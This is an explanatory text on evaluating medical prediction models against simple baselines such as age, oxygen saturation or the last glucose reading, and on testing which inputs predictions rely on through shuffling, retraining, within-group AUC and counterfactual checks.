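A skill figure also needs an interval, which evaluators often calculate with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a random sample of the unseen patients, as large as the original group and with repeats allowed, and calculates both average errors and the skill on that sample. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the skill values gives the interval. The interval is paired because each draw keeps a patient's two errors together. Where patients have many records each, the evaluator has to draw whole patients rather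 than single records. Namazi and Shakeri (2026) did this 2,000 times in *From Prediction to Practice*, a comparison of glucose forecasters.

Pairing each patient's two errors can change whether the difference between a model and a single input is distinguishable from zero. Suppose that in 400 patients the mean absolute error is 13 mg/dL for the model and 14 mg/dL for the last reading. Both sets of absolute errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, and a patient's two errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the evaluator treats the errors as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference is 1 ± 1.4 mg/dL, which includes zero. The paired interval is 1 ± 0.6 mg/dL, which excludes zero. It is narrower because patients with large errors under one method usually have large errors under the other. The model's skill relative to the last reading is 1 − 13/14 ≈ 7%, with an interval of about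 3% to 11%.

A higher AUC means better performance, so the evaluator subtracts the baseline's AUC from the model's and bootstraps the difference in the same way as for an error measure.

### Twenty-two Covid-19 models

The best-known test of this kind dates from the first wave of Covid-19. A regularly updated review had already listed 145 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course when Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) published *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*. They tested every model from the review that they could rebuild from its published description and apply to their own hospital's data. Seventeen had been developed for Covid-19, ten of them in China, and the other five were older scores for emergency, infection or general hospital patients.

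The test patients were 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital in London between February and April 2020, with a median age of 66. Of these, 180 deteriorated, meaning they died or needed breathing support beyond ordinary oxygen, and 115 died. Each model used measurements taken at admission to predict the outcome it was built for, or a close equivalent.

Gupta and colleagues also named five single inputs in advance: age, a frailty score, oxygen saturation while breathing ordinary air, and two blood tests (C-reactive protein and lymphocyte count). Of the five, oxygen saturation best predicted deterioration and age best predicted death.

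| Outcome | Prediction from | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration within 1 day | NEWS2, a routine early-warning score | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) |
| Deterioration within 14 days | Carr "final" model | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) |
| Deterioration during the hospital stay | Best of seven models | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) |
| Deterioration during the hospital stay | Oxygen saturation alone | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |
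| Death in hospital | Best two of seven models | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) and 0.76 (0.69–0.82) |
| Death in hospital | Age alone | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |

None of the seven models for deterioration during the stay ranked patients better than oxygen saturation alone. The two models with an AUC of 0.78 predicted over shorter periods, which was generally easier, so their lead of 0.02 over oxygen saturation is not a fair comparison. NEWS2 also includes oxygen saturation directly, and the Carr model includes it through the NEWS2 score. The best two models for death both include age.

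Some models performed worse than one of their own inputs used alone. One 12-item score recorded oxygen saturation only as below 93% or not, and its AUC for deterioration was 0.72. Dividing inputs at a threshold may explain part of the poorer performance, since the score records saturations of 92% and 75% as the same value.

Gupta and colleagues then compared net benefit at risk thresholds from 0 to 50%. Net benefit counts correct treatments and subtracts wrong ones, weighted by their harm. At the higher thresholds every model was better than treating everyone, but no model was consistently better than the best single input across the range. The models' predicted risks were badly off in these patients, but poor calibration can't explain this result because the team recalibrated every model and single input to the London data before comparing them.

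The single inputs had a small advantage, because the team picked the best of the five using the same 411 patients. A bootstrap check suggested that fitting the single-input predictions to those patients had barely inflated their results. Some models were also at a disadvantage because they needed lactate dehydrogenase, a blood marker of tissue damage, which the hospital had measured in only 183 patients. The team had to estimate the missing values. And with intervals of about ±0.05 around each AUC, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the better models. Its results justify the conclusion that none of the 22 models had performed well enough for routine care, but they don't prove that no model could predict better than age or oxygen saturation alone.

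The later ISARIC 4C model's AUC across UK regions and the 0.76 for oxygen saturation in London come from different patients. The model's AUC looks no better, but an evaluator would have to test the model and oxygen saturation on the same patients to find out what the model adds.

A model whose predictions depend mostly on a patient's age can have a similar AUC across hospitals, as long as age predicts death about equally well in each. Its performance gaps will then be small, and its developer may attribute that stability to the blood tests and the modelling.

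### Forecasting glucose from the last reading

Glucose rarely changes much in the few minutes between a continuous monitor's readings, because the body takes time to absorb food and insulin takes time to act. In one trial that Namazi and Shakeri used, half of the readings lay outside the range from 119 to 191 mg/dL. Yet using the last reading as the forecast for half an hour later gave an RMSE of only 19.6 mg/dL. A model can therefore look accurate just because its input includes the current value.

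In *MetaboNet-Bench*, Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) compared six trained models with two baselines on public data from people with type 1 diabetes who use insulin pumps. One baseline carries the last reading forward, and the other extends a straight line drawn through the past 15 minutes of readings. The table gives the RMSE in mg/dL for both baselines and two of the trained models, ridge regression (a linear method) and GluForecast (the team's own neural network and the most accurate model in the comparison).

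| Forecast | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading | 5.71 | 15.11 | 26.28 | 41.52 |
| Straight line | 4.68 | 14.69 | 30.60 | 60.92 |
| Ridge regression | 3.85 | 11.46 | 22.03 | 36.46 |
| GluForecast | 3.57 | 10.39 | 19.95 | 33.17 |
| GluForecast's skill against the last reading | 37% | 31% | 24% | 20% |

The straight line beats the last reading for up to 15 minutes and then falls behind, because glucose doesn't keep rising or falling at the same rate. The trained models beat both baselines at 30 and 60 minutes, so they learn something useful. Much of it is simple, though, since ridge regression achieves two thirds of GluForecast's improvement over the last reading at 30 minutes.

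These data also show how comparison with a baseline can explain a gap. GluForecast's 30-minute error was 19.70 mg/dL for people whose earlier records were in the training data and 20.06 mg/dL for new people. The error of the carry-forward baseline also rose, from 25.94 to 26.42 mg/dL, so GluForecast's skill was 24.1% in both groups. Its error was higher for new people because their glucose was slightly harder to predict.

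### Low glucose and alarms

Average error over all readings barely reflects how well a method predicts dangerous lows, because most readings are normal or high. When Jeffries and colleagues looked only at the lowest glucose values, the straight line was the most accurate method for forecasts of up to 30 minutes. The line continues a fall into low values, whereas a model trained to minimise average error tends to predict values nearer the middle.

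This result overstates the straight line's accuracy, because it includes only moments when glucose really was low and so excludes all the line's false alarms. Over all readings, 2.6% of the straight line's 30-minute forecasts fell in the three riskiest zones of a clinical error grid, compared with 1.4% for the last reading and 0.5% for GluForecast.

A fairer test also counts false alarms. Namazi and Shakeri compared forecasting methods on data from four trials of automated insulin delivery. An alarm sounded when any forecast for the next hour fell below a cutoff. They set each method's cutoff on separate patients to give about two false alarms per patient per day. An alarm based on the last reading can do well in this test because its cutoff can be above 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low glucose, so it sounds while glucose is still falling.

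If any warning before the low counted, the last reading caught 99% of lows in the DCLP3 trial, 91% in DCLP5 and 92% in PEDAP. The best trained models caught nearly 100%, 94% and 96%. But a warning five minutes ahead may leave too little time to eat something. When Namazi and Shakeri required at least 15 minutes' notice, the differences were much larger:

| Trial (ages) | Last reading | Three-input linear model | Best other trained model |
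|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 (14–71) | 75% | 91% | 92% |
| IOBP2 (6–79) | 67% | 84% | 86% |
| DCLP5 (6–13) | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| PEDAP (2–5) | 30% | 31% | 50% |

The three inputs are the last reading, its change over the past five minutes, and an estimate of how much insulin is still active. In the two trials that included adults, this small model was practically as good as the best of seven others. In the two trials of young children, the best neural networks caught many more lows than it did. Whether a simple baseline is good enough can therefore depend on the age of the patients as well as on the task. (The false-alarm rates on the test patients ranged from about 1.9 to 2.8 a day, so the methods were not perfectly matched.)

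### What "no risk" means in a 60-minute forecast

A baseline also makes percentages easier to interpret. In *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on data from 101 White and 104 Black people with type 1 diabetes to forecast glucose an hour ahead. They classified each forecast by the harm that acting on it could cause. Depending on how they trained the networks, 72% to 75% of forecasts carried no risk.

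A forecast of no change over the next hour fell in the same zone 69% of the time, so the networks added 3 to 6 percentage points. Networks trained only on a person's own earlier data had larger errors than the no-change forecast, with an RMSE of 2.54 against 2.45 mmol/L for White participants and 2.63 against 2.41 mmol/L for Black participants (1 mmol/L is 18 mg/dL).

The study also includes a test on an unseen group. Networks trained only on White participants had an RMSE of 2.01 mmol/L for other White participants and 2.06 for Black participants, a gap of +0.05. Networks trained only on Black participants had an RMSE of 2.05 for other Black participants. Leaving Black participants out of the training data therefore raised their RMSE by about 0.01 mmol/L, and both versions had a skill of about 15% against the no-change forecast. Here the small gap does reflect a model that transfers well,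 although its advantage over the baseline is modest in either group.

### Why steadier glucose flatters a forecaster

The carry-forward error is the amount by which glucose changes. A model that mostly repeats the last reading will therefore have a smaller error in any group whose glucose changes less, even if nothing else it learned is useful there.

In an invented example, the root-mean-square change in glucose between readings is 20 mg/dL in the development population. Carry-forward, which predicts no change, therefore has an RMSE of 20 mg/dL. A trained model's predicted changes have a root mean square of 12 mg/dL, and its errors are uncorrelated with them. Its RMSE is therefore √(20² − 12²) = 16 mg/dL, which is 20% lower than carry-forward's, giving it a skill of 20%.

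In an unseen group, glucose changes by only 9 mg/dL. The model still predicts changes of 12 mg/dL, but these are now uncorrelated with the real changes, so its RMSE is √(9² + 12²) = 15. Carry-forward has an RMSE of 9, so the model's skill is 1 − 15/9 = −67%. The ward would get much better predictions from carry-forward, even though the model's gap of −1 looks like an improvement.

Real overnight forecasts show a milder version of this. In DCLP3, one of Namazi and Shakeri's neural networks had an RMSE for 60-minute forecasts of 22.3 mg/dL over the whole day and 15.9 mg/dL between midnight and 6 a.m. The carry-forward error fell more, from 27.9 to 18.3 mg/dL, so the network's skill dropped from 20% to 13% even though its error fell. These are the same patients at different hours, but a ward of patients with steady glucose could have the same effect.

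### Blood pressure and the calibration reading

Some devices that estimate blood pressure from the pulse waveform first need a reading from an ordinary cuff. They then use the waveform to estimate how much the pressure has changed since that reading, and add this change to the cuff reading. If the pressure hasn't changed much, the result will be close to the true pressure whether or not the waveform contains any information.

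Suppose people's average systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and each person's pressure varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg. If the values are normally distributed, predicting the overall average for everyone gives an MAE of about 13 mmHg, while repeating each person's single cuff reading gives about 8 mmHg. A developer who compares a device calibrated with that reading only against the overall average could credit the waveform with a 40% reduction in MAE that comes entirely from the cuff. The right baseline is the same cuff reading, carried forward to the times when the evaluator tests the device.

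A model can also learn a person's usual pressure from the training data. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods*, Mathew, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of neural network on recordings with normal blood pressure. In their calibration-based test, the recordings apparently came from people whose other recordings were in the training data. Their calibration-free test used 62 new people.

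The best network had a systolic MAE of 4.75 mmHg in the first test and 6.34 mmHg in the second, which used people it had never seen. The new people's systolic pressures had a standard deviation of only 8.8 mmHg, so a constant prediction would have an error of about 7.0 mmHg if the pressures were roughly normally distributed. The network's error was only about 10% lower than that. For diastolic pressure (the lower reading), its error of 4.34 mmHg was practically the same as that of a constant prediction.

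That network also used age, sex and body mass index. Adding them cut its systolic error from 6.01 to 4.75 mmHg for people in the training data, but only from 6.39 to 6.34 for new people. A plausible reason is that these three facts help a network identify a person it was trained on and predict that person's usual pressure, and Mathew and colleagues suspect this kind of overfitting. They compared the waveform alone with the waveform plus the three facts, so their results don't show how well the three facts would predict pressure without the waveform.

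Predicting the same value for everyone can also meet the usual accuracy limits for blood-pressure devices. In these data, predicting the training average of 67.9 mmHg for every new person's diastolic pressure would give a mean error of 0.5 mmHg and a standard deviation of 5.5 mmHg, well within the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg. Almost any method would look accurate in people whose blood pressures are so similar.

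In *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion*, Kaetheeswaran, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 40 people whose pressures varied more. They used a Google Pixel Watch to record the pulse waveform and the heart's electrical activity as people sat, stood and walked. They tested the model on each person after training it on the others, so it had no cuff reading from that person. The MAE was 9.13 mmHg for systolic pressure and 7.77 mmHg for diastolic pressure.

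The watch model's systolic error is larger than the 6.34 mmHg in the benchmark, but its skill is higher. With a standard deviation of 18.2 mmHg, predicting a constant would give an error of roughly 14.5 mmHg, and the watch model's error is about 37% lower. For diastolic pressure, the same calculation gives a reduction of only about 12%.

The waveform may not account for all of the 37%. The model also received demographic information, the participants were aged 19 to 75, and blood pressure tends to rise with age. Kaetheeswaran and colleagues report that the full set of inputs did better on new people than smaller sets, which suggests that the signals add something. Comparing the full model with one that uses only age, sex and body mass, on the same 40 people, would measure how much they add.

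### When the model wins, and when one input is enough

HealthFormer, a complex health model published in 2026, beat a baseline of age, sex and body mass on most of the outcomes in its evaluation. A hospital would still need the result for the outcome it wants to predict, because the baseline may predict some outcomes just as well.

Glucose forecasting also has clear successes. In *GlucoAgent*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model writes and runs a new analysis for each forecast, using the person's glucose, meals, heart rate and activity. For nine people held out for testing, its RMSE was 16.4 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 26.5 at two hours, compared with 20.4 and 38.0 when the last reading was used as the forecast. Its skill therefore rose from 20% at 30 minutes to 30% at two hours, as the last reading became out of date. Nine people are too few for a precise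 estimate, but the improvement is large enough to be worth testing further. By contrast, a general forecasting network called Timer, with only 12 hours of glucose data, had a skill of under 2% at 30 minutes.

A developer whose model fails to beat its baseline may object that the comparison is unfair, because some outcomes have one strong predictor and few other useful ones. Age, for example, may hold nearly all the information in admission records about who will die. The baseline's error would then already be close to the lowest achievable, and better modelling could have helped little.

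That may well be true, and it would mean the developer hadn't built a bad model, but it doesn't give the hospital a reason to use the model. Age and oxygen saturation are available as soon as a patient arrives, whereas several of the Covid-19 models needed blood tests that most patients in London hadn't had. A one-input rule is also easier to check, and when it goes wrong, a doctor can see why.

A model that only matches its baseline on average could still be useful if it does better where the baseline is weakest. For example, carrying the last reading forward predicts poorly for a patient who has just eaten or started steroids. The developer would have to specify such patients in advance and show that the model outperforms the baseline in them, as with any other group.

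Otherwise the claim for the model should narrow from "predicts death from seven inputs and works in new hospitals" to "ranks patients about as well as their age does". This result doesn't show whether the model gets its accuracy from age or from other inputs that carry the same information. An evaluator can test this by removing or shuffling inputs.

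## Testing which inputs the predictions depend on

Suppose a model uses age and six blood tests to predict which patients will die in hospital. At a new hospital its AUC is 0.76, and age alone gives the same AUC. The evaluator still needs to know whether the model relies on age or on the blood tests. For example, a change in how the hospital measures the blood tests would make the predictions worse only if the model relies on those tests.

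### Shuffling inputs

To shuffle age, the evaluator randomly reassigns the ages among the test patients, leaving each patient's blood tests unchanged. The evaluator then runs the same model and compares its performance with the original figure. Chance may skew the result of a single shuffle, so *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for such tests, recommends several repetitions.

If shuffling age cuts the AUC from 0.76 to 0.57, the ranking depends heavily on age. The evaluator can also keep each patient's age and shuffle the six blood tests as a block, so that each patient receives all six results from one other person. If the AUC only falls to 0.74, the blood tests add little and the model is close to a rule based on age alone. Shuffling the blood tests one at a time could miss a real contribution, because the five intact results may still carry much of the information in the sixth.

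Neither shuffle shows how well a model built without the shuffled inputs would perform. The unchanged model still uses the shuffled values in its predictions, which adds errors that a model without those inputs would not have.

### When inputs are correlated

A hypothetical model predicts the level of a drug in the blood from a patient's age and loss of kidney function. Both inputs are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true level, relative to the average, is 3 × age + 3 × kidney loss + noise, where the noise has a variance of 16. The model has learned both coefficients exactly.

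| What the evaluator does with age | Mean squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Shuffles it among all patients | 34.0 | 5.8 |
| Shuffles it among patients with the same kidney function | 19.4 | 4.4 |
| Retrains the model without it | 17.7 | 4.2 |

Shuffling age among all patients more than doubles the model's squared error, but a model retrained without age is almost as accurate as the original. Kidney loss already contains most of the information in age, so retraining compensates for the missing input by raising the multiplier on kidney loss from 3 to 5.7.

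Shuffling also creates patients who hardly exist, such as a 90-year-old with the kidneys of a 20-year-old. A flexible model's predictions for such patients can be almost anything, because its training data included none. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that scores from shuffling correlated inputs can be highly misleading for this reason. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case in which two inputs are identical and neither is related to the outcome. The model subtracts one from the other, so it predicts zero for everyone, with a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling one of the inputs raises the error to 3, which makes a useless input look important.

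*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes methods that keep the altered patients realistic. The third row of the table shows one simple way to do this. In *TRIP* (2025), two correlated inputs in simulated data scored much higher with unrestricted shuffling than with restricted shuffling.

By contrast, restricted shuffling estimates the same quantity as retraining and can make an important input look unimportant when another input is closely correlated with it, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). In the drug example, the restricted shuffle raises the squared error by 3.4, twice the 1.7 from retraining, because the shuffled ages add an error of their own. Unrestricted shuffling is closer to what would happen if a hospital's age column became corrupted, whereas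 retraining shows how much accuracy a developer would lose by leaving age out.

The retrained model uses only kidney loss, so shuffling the age column can't affect its predictions. Yet those predictions still have a correlation of 0.90 with age, compared with 0.97 for the original model. An evaluator who wants to know whether predictions mostly follow age should therefore also calculate that correlation and shuffle closely related inputs together.

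### Retraining without an input

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these tests to one model. The model is a neural network trained on repeated blood tests from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) or ovarian cancer. It uses 39 routine laboratory measurements, age and sex to predict which of 162 complications a patient will develop within two years.

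They first masked one input at a time in the trained model, replacing its values with zeros and marking them as missing. Masking age lowered the AUC for cardiovascular disease and for death more than masking any other input. For kidney disease, the most important inputs were two estimates of how fast the kidneys filter blood (eGFR). Masking one lowered the AUC by 0.043, masking the other lowered it by 0.039, and masking both lowered it by 0.086.

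They then retrained the network without age or without sex and tested it again in Munich and on two American datasets: MIMIC-IV, which comes from critical care, and MMRF CoMMpass, a myeloma registry.

| Retrained without | Change in AUC, Munich | Change, MIMIC-IV | Change, MMRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.004 | −0.014 | −0.029 |
| Age | +0.004 | −0.013 | −0.024 |

In Munich, where the full model had an AUC of 0.740, age and sex seemed unnecessary. They mattered more on the external datasets, especially MMRF. Lübberstedt and colleagues point out that laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine and age, so a network without the age column can still recover age from eGFR and creatinine. It can't do this on MMRF, which contains no eGFR.

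The masking and retraining results aren't strictly comparable, because the masking figures are for particular groups of diagnoses, while the retraining figures average over many. A loss confined to heart disease could disappear in that average. The external losses are also modest, but a developer who tested only in Munich would have seen no reason to keep age and sex, and would have produced a model that worked slightly worse elsewhere.

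### What attribution scores measure

SHAP, a widely used attribution score, takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. For a patient who is one standard deviation above average in both age and kidney loss, the drug model with both inputs predicts a level 6 units above average, and SHAP in its usual form credits 3 units to each input. The model without age predicts a level 5.7 units above average, and SHAP credits all 5.7 to kidney loss. The two models make nearly the same predictions for nearly everyone, but SHAP gives age half the credit in the first and none in the second.

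Ewald and colleagues note that SHAP values depend only on the model's predictions, not on the true outcomes. If drug levels at a new hospital had nothing to do with age, adding 3 units for this patient, as the first model does, would be an error, but the SHAP value would still be 3 units. A developer can use SHAP to see how a model arrived at a prediction, but a SHAP plot that looks medically sensible is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, in the development population or anywhere else.

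Models built from decision trees often come with another score, information gain. Each branch of a tree divides patients by one input, and the gain is how much that division improves the fit to the training data. The gains for one input are added up and expressed as a percentage of the total for all inputs.

*General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations* (Chen, Sheu and Chuang, 2025) reports this percentage for age in three public datasets. It was 84.93% for osteoporosis (1,958 people), 29.58% for thyroid disease and 1.87% for pneumonia.

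Age accounted for 84.93% of the gain, which is the improvement in how well the trees fit these people's data. Without age, the model might lose less than 85% of its accuracy, because other inputs could replace it. Training can also divide the gain arbitrarily between correlated inputs. If the dataset had also included year of birth, each of the two columns could have received about 42% of the gain, with no change in the predictions.

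The figure also depends on who was in the dataset. Half the people had osteoporosis even though the median age was 32, so those with the disease were probably much older than those without it. Age varies far less among patients who are all over 75, so it would be less useful for distinguishing those who have the disease from those who don't.

High information gain can also come from an error in the data. Chen and colleagues replaced age and sex with numbers from a network they had trained on Taiwanese insurance records. In one version, the network processed records sorted by age in sequences of 120. The AUC for osteoporosis then rose from 0.921 to 1.000, and the demographic inputs gained importance. Age and sex alone can't distinguish two people who share both, so perfect prediction suggests that the sorted sequences leaked other information, perhaps through the order of the records. Chen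 and colleagues instead present the result as a success of the method. Information gain alone doesn't show whether an input's importance comes from such a leak or from a real effect of age.

### Comparing patients who share the value

An evaluator can remove most of age's contribution to a ranking by comparing only patients of similar age. For the hospital-death model, this means calculating the AUC within five-year age bands.

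Suppose 10 of 100 patients aged 60 to 64 die, and 40 of 100 patients aged 80 to 84 die. A model that predicts a 10% risk for everyone in the younger band and 40% for everyone in the older one is perfectly calibrated. Pairing each of the 50 patients who died with each of the 150 who survived gives 7,500 pairs. The model predicts a higher risk for the patient who died in 3,600 pairs, a higher risk for the survivor in 600, and the same risk for both in 3,300. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. Within each band it is 0.50, so the model can't help a doctor tell which of two 82-year-olds is more likely to die.

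A single band often contains too few deaths to estimate the AUC reliably. The evaluator can instead pool all pairs in which both patients are in the same band and report one figure with a bootstrap interval.

The cancer model shows how much of an AUC can come from differences between groups. Its AUC for metastatic disease was 0.73 across all patients, but 0.61 among those with myeloma and 0.64 among those with ovarian cancer. Certain metastases were common in ovarian cancer and rare in myeloma, so the model could rank many pairs of patients correctly just by telling the two cancers apart. Doctors already know which cancer a patient has.

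A lower AUC within narrow age bands does not prove that the model uses the age column. The drug model without age would also have a lower AUC within these bands, because kidney loss varies less among people of the same age.

The AUC within a group is also unaffected by any error that is the same for everyone in it. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* with a network that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They biased the network by adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of disease for every woman. The largest amount, 2, raises a woman's predicted probability from 20% to 65% but leaves the AUC among women unchanged.

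### Changing the value for the same patient

An evaluator can test how much a prediction depends on one input by changing that input for a patient, leaving the rest alone, and comparing the two predictions. If a patient's predicted risk of death falls from 22% to 9% when the recorded age changes from 81 to 61, the prediction for that patient depends strongly on recorded age. The test needs no outcomes, so a hospital can run it before any of its patients have been followed up. But without outcomes, it can't show whether the change in predicted risk is correct.

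When an evaluator changes a patient's age, inputs calculated from age, such as eGFR, have to change too. Otherwise the inputs are inconsistent, and the test misses the part of the model's dependence on age that comes through eGFR.

Age can't be changed in an X-ray by editing a column, as it can in a table, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a network that generates images of the same patient at another age or as the other sex, while keeping the disease the same. They made 16 versions per patient, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90, and averaged the classifier's loss over them. When the artificial bias against women was introduced by adding 1 to the log-odds, the ordinary loss on the real images barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.443, while the averaged loss rose from 0.594 to 0.771.

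Ibrahim and colleagues also counted how often changing an image changed the classifier's decision. When they trained the classifier on one hospital's images and tested it on another's, the rate was 14.3% without deliberate bias and 17.4% with the strongest age bias. The 14.3% is large compared with the 3.1-point difference. Some of it may reflect real dependence on age and sex, but some may come from flaws in the generated images, since they acknowledge that their measures depend on a realistic generator. The rate is probably more useful for comparing classifiers than for judging a single one.

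The test also assumes that age should not affect the predictions. That is reasonable for detecting fluid around a lung, but predictions of ten-year survival should differ between patients aged 50 and 80.

### Repeating the tests in the unseen group

An input can help in one population and do harm in another while the model goes on using it in the same way. Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's illness-severity score from several inputs, including the number of times nurses checked the patient today. It adds 8 points for each standard deviation of that number, and all other sources of error have a variance of 36. In the development hospital, nurses check sicker patients more often and 8 points is correct. In a second hospital every patient gets the same planned number of checks, give or take a few at random, so the true slope is 0. In a third, most checks are for people recovering well from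 surgery, and the true slope is −8. If the number of checks is unrelated to the other inputs, the model's mean squared errors are:

| True slope | Real values | Shuffled values | Everyone set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 (development hospital) | 36 | 164 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| −8 | 292 | 164 | 100 |

Shuffling the nursing checks raises the error by 128 in the first hospital, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it by 128 in the third. It changes the model's predictions by the same amount in all three, with a root mean square of about 11 points, so the model depends on the checks equally in each hospital. The evaluator should record how much the predictions change as well as how much the error changes, because someone who saw only the second hospital's error might think the model ignored the checks.

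The effect of shuffling an input also depends on how much the input varies. If its standard deviation is half as large in the unseen group, shuffling it changes the squared error by a quarter as much, even if the true slope is the same. Shuffling age among patients over 75 may have little effect because their ages are similar.

### Reliance on a clinician's action

A model's reliance on an input is stable if the input's relation to the outcome holds wherever hospitals will use the model. Age, for example, predicts death almost everywhere. The last glucose reading and a recent cuff blood pressure reading are also dependable as long as glucose and blood pressure change slowly. The number of nursing checks is a fragile input because it depends on how a hospital organises its work.

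Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, examine a fragile input that can look excellent. When a doctor suspects that a patient is deteriorating and orders a test, the order is in the record before the model makes its prediction, so using it breaks no timing rule. But the prediction may then reflect the doctor's suspicion.

They give an example in which two groups of clinicians each see 200 patients, 100 of whom are deteriorating. The more reliable clinicians order the test for 90 of the deteriorating patients and 10 of the others. The less reliable ones order it for 60 of the deteriorating patients and 40 of the others. The model's only input is whether the test was ordered, not which clinician ordered it. In the combined data, 150 of the 200 patients with an order are deteriorating, as are 50 of the 200 without one, so the model learns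 to predict a 75% chance of deterioration with an order and 25% without.

| | More reliable clinicians | Less reliable clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk after an order | 75% | 75% |
| Patients with an order who are deteriorating | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the model | 90% | 60% |
| Mean squared error of the predicted probability | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |

For the less reliable clinicians, the model does worse than predicting 50% for every patient, which would give a mean squared error of 0.25. The patients and their illness are the same in both groups, and the only difference is what an order indicates about the patient.

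If the more reliable clinicians see a share w of a hospital's patients, the model's accuracy there is 0.6 + 0.3w. In the development data, w is one half and accuracy is 75%. At a hospital with only the less reliable clinicians, accuracy is 60%, a gap of 15 points. With only the more reliable ones, it is 90%, a gap of −15 points, which a developer could easily present as evidence of robustness. The gap is zero at a hospital with the same mix as the development data. Monitoring the number of orders wouldn't reveal any of this, because half the patients have an order whatever the mix of clinicians.

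The model also can't help a hospital catch deterioration before its doctors do. Until someone orders a test, every patient gets a prediction of 25%, whether they are deteriorating or stable.

These numbers are invented, but results for real sepsis models suggest that the problem occurs. Yang and colleagues cite a study of an early model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Its AUC was 0.62 when the evaluators included every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after the first sign of planned treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In a similar test, an updated version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 before the exclusion and 0.80 to 0.90 after it. The exclusion also changes which patients and how much time the test covers, so doctors' suspicions may not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47.

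Yang and colleagues warn that deleting the orders from the inputs may not be enough to remove the influence of staff suspicion. Staff also measure blood pressure more often when they suspect a problem, so the timing of ordinary measurements still reflects their suspicion. Some orders don't reflect suspicion at all, since some hospitals order the same tests for everyone. The evaluator therefore has to ask staff why each important input gets recorded, and test the model on predictions made before the first order or written note of concern.

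### Traces of the site or device

Images and signals carry traces of where and how staff recorded them. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten networks that turn microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers for other models to use. A simple classifier using the numbers from one network, Phikon-v2, was 99.3% accurate at identifying which of five medical centres an image came from and 83% accurate at identifying which of five cancers the patient had.

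These traces of the source centre caused mistakes when de Jong and colleagues classified each image by the most similar images in the training data. When the cancer predicted using Phikon-v2 was wrong, the closest image with that wrong label came from the same centre as the test image more than 95% of the time. By chance, this would happen 20% of the time.

But a trace in the data doesn't always affect a model's predictions. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) test whether it does. They train one classifier on data in which the recording device is associated with the diagnosis, and a control classifier on the same data weighted to remove the association. They then test both on the same held-out recordings, weighted first to keep the association and then to reverse it. If the reversal lowers the first classifier's AUC more than the control's, the extra drop measures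 how much the first classifier relies on the device.

They checked the method on recordings of brain activity (EEG) where they already knew the answer. Software can express the same EEG recording relative to different reference electrodes, which changes the signal but nothing about the patient. When one reference was associated with abnormal recordings in training, the classifier's AUC fell by 0.20 to 0.22 once that association was reversed, while the control's AUC did not fall. Switching the reference changed the classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control. Removing the part of the signal's representation that encoded the reference eliminated the extra loss, but changed AUC on ordinary test data, including data with a different reference, by less than 0.002. Ordinary transfer tests had therefore not revealed that the classifier relied on the reference.

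Next they tested classifiers on 8,888 heart recordings (ECGs) from two devices at one site. Normal recordings made up 82% of those from one device and 29% of those from the other. The extra loss was 0.023 for a classifier based on the ECGFounder network and 0.060 for one based on CLEF-Small. The ECGFounder classifier therefore relied less on which device was used, even though the device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's output.

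These losses reflect more than the hardware, because the two devices were used in different years and for different kinds of patients. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year had an extra loss of 0.061. Removing the device trace also lowers performance when the trace overlaps with signs of disease. For ECGFounder, removal eliminated 91% of the extra loss and lowered the AUC by only 0.004, but for CLEF-Small it lowered the AUC by 0.039, well over the limit of 0.01 set by Mussabayeva and colleagues.

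### Shortcuts that both populations share

A shortcut that works equally well in the development population and the unseen group produces no performance gap. Suppose staff at two hospitals use a portable bedside machine to X-ray 90% of patients with Covid-19 but only 10% of other patients, and half the patients at each hospital have Covid-19. A model that detects only whether the portable machine was used would be 90% accurate at both hospitals. A constant prediction would be 50% accurate, and a prediction based on age alone may well be less accurate than the model too.

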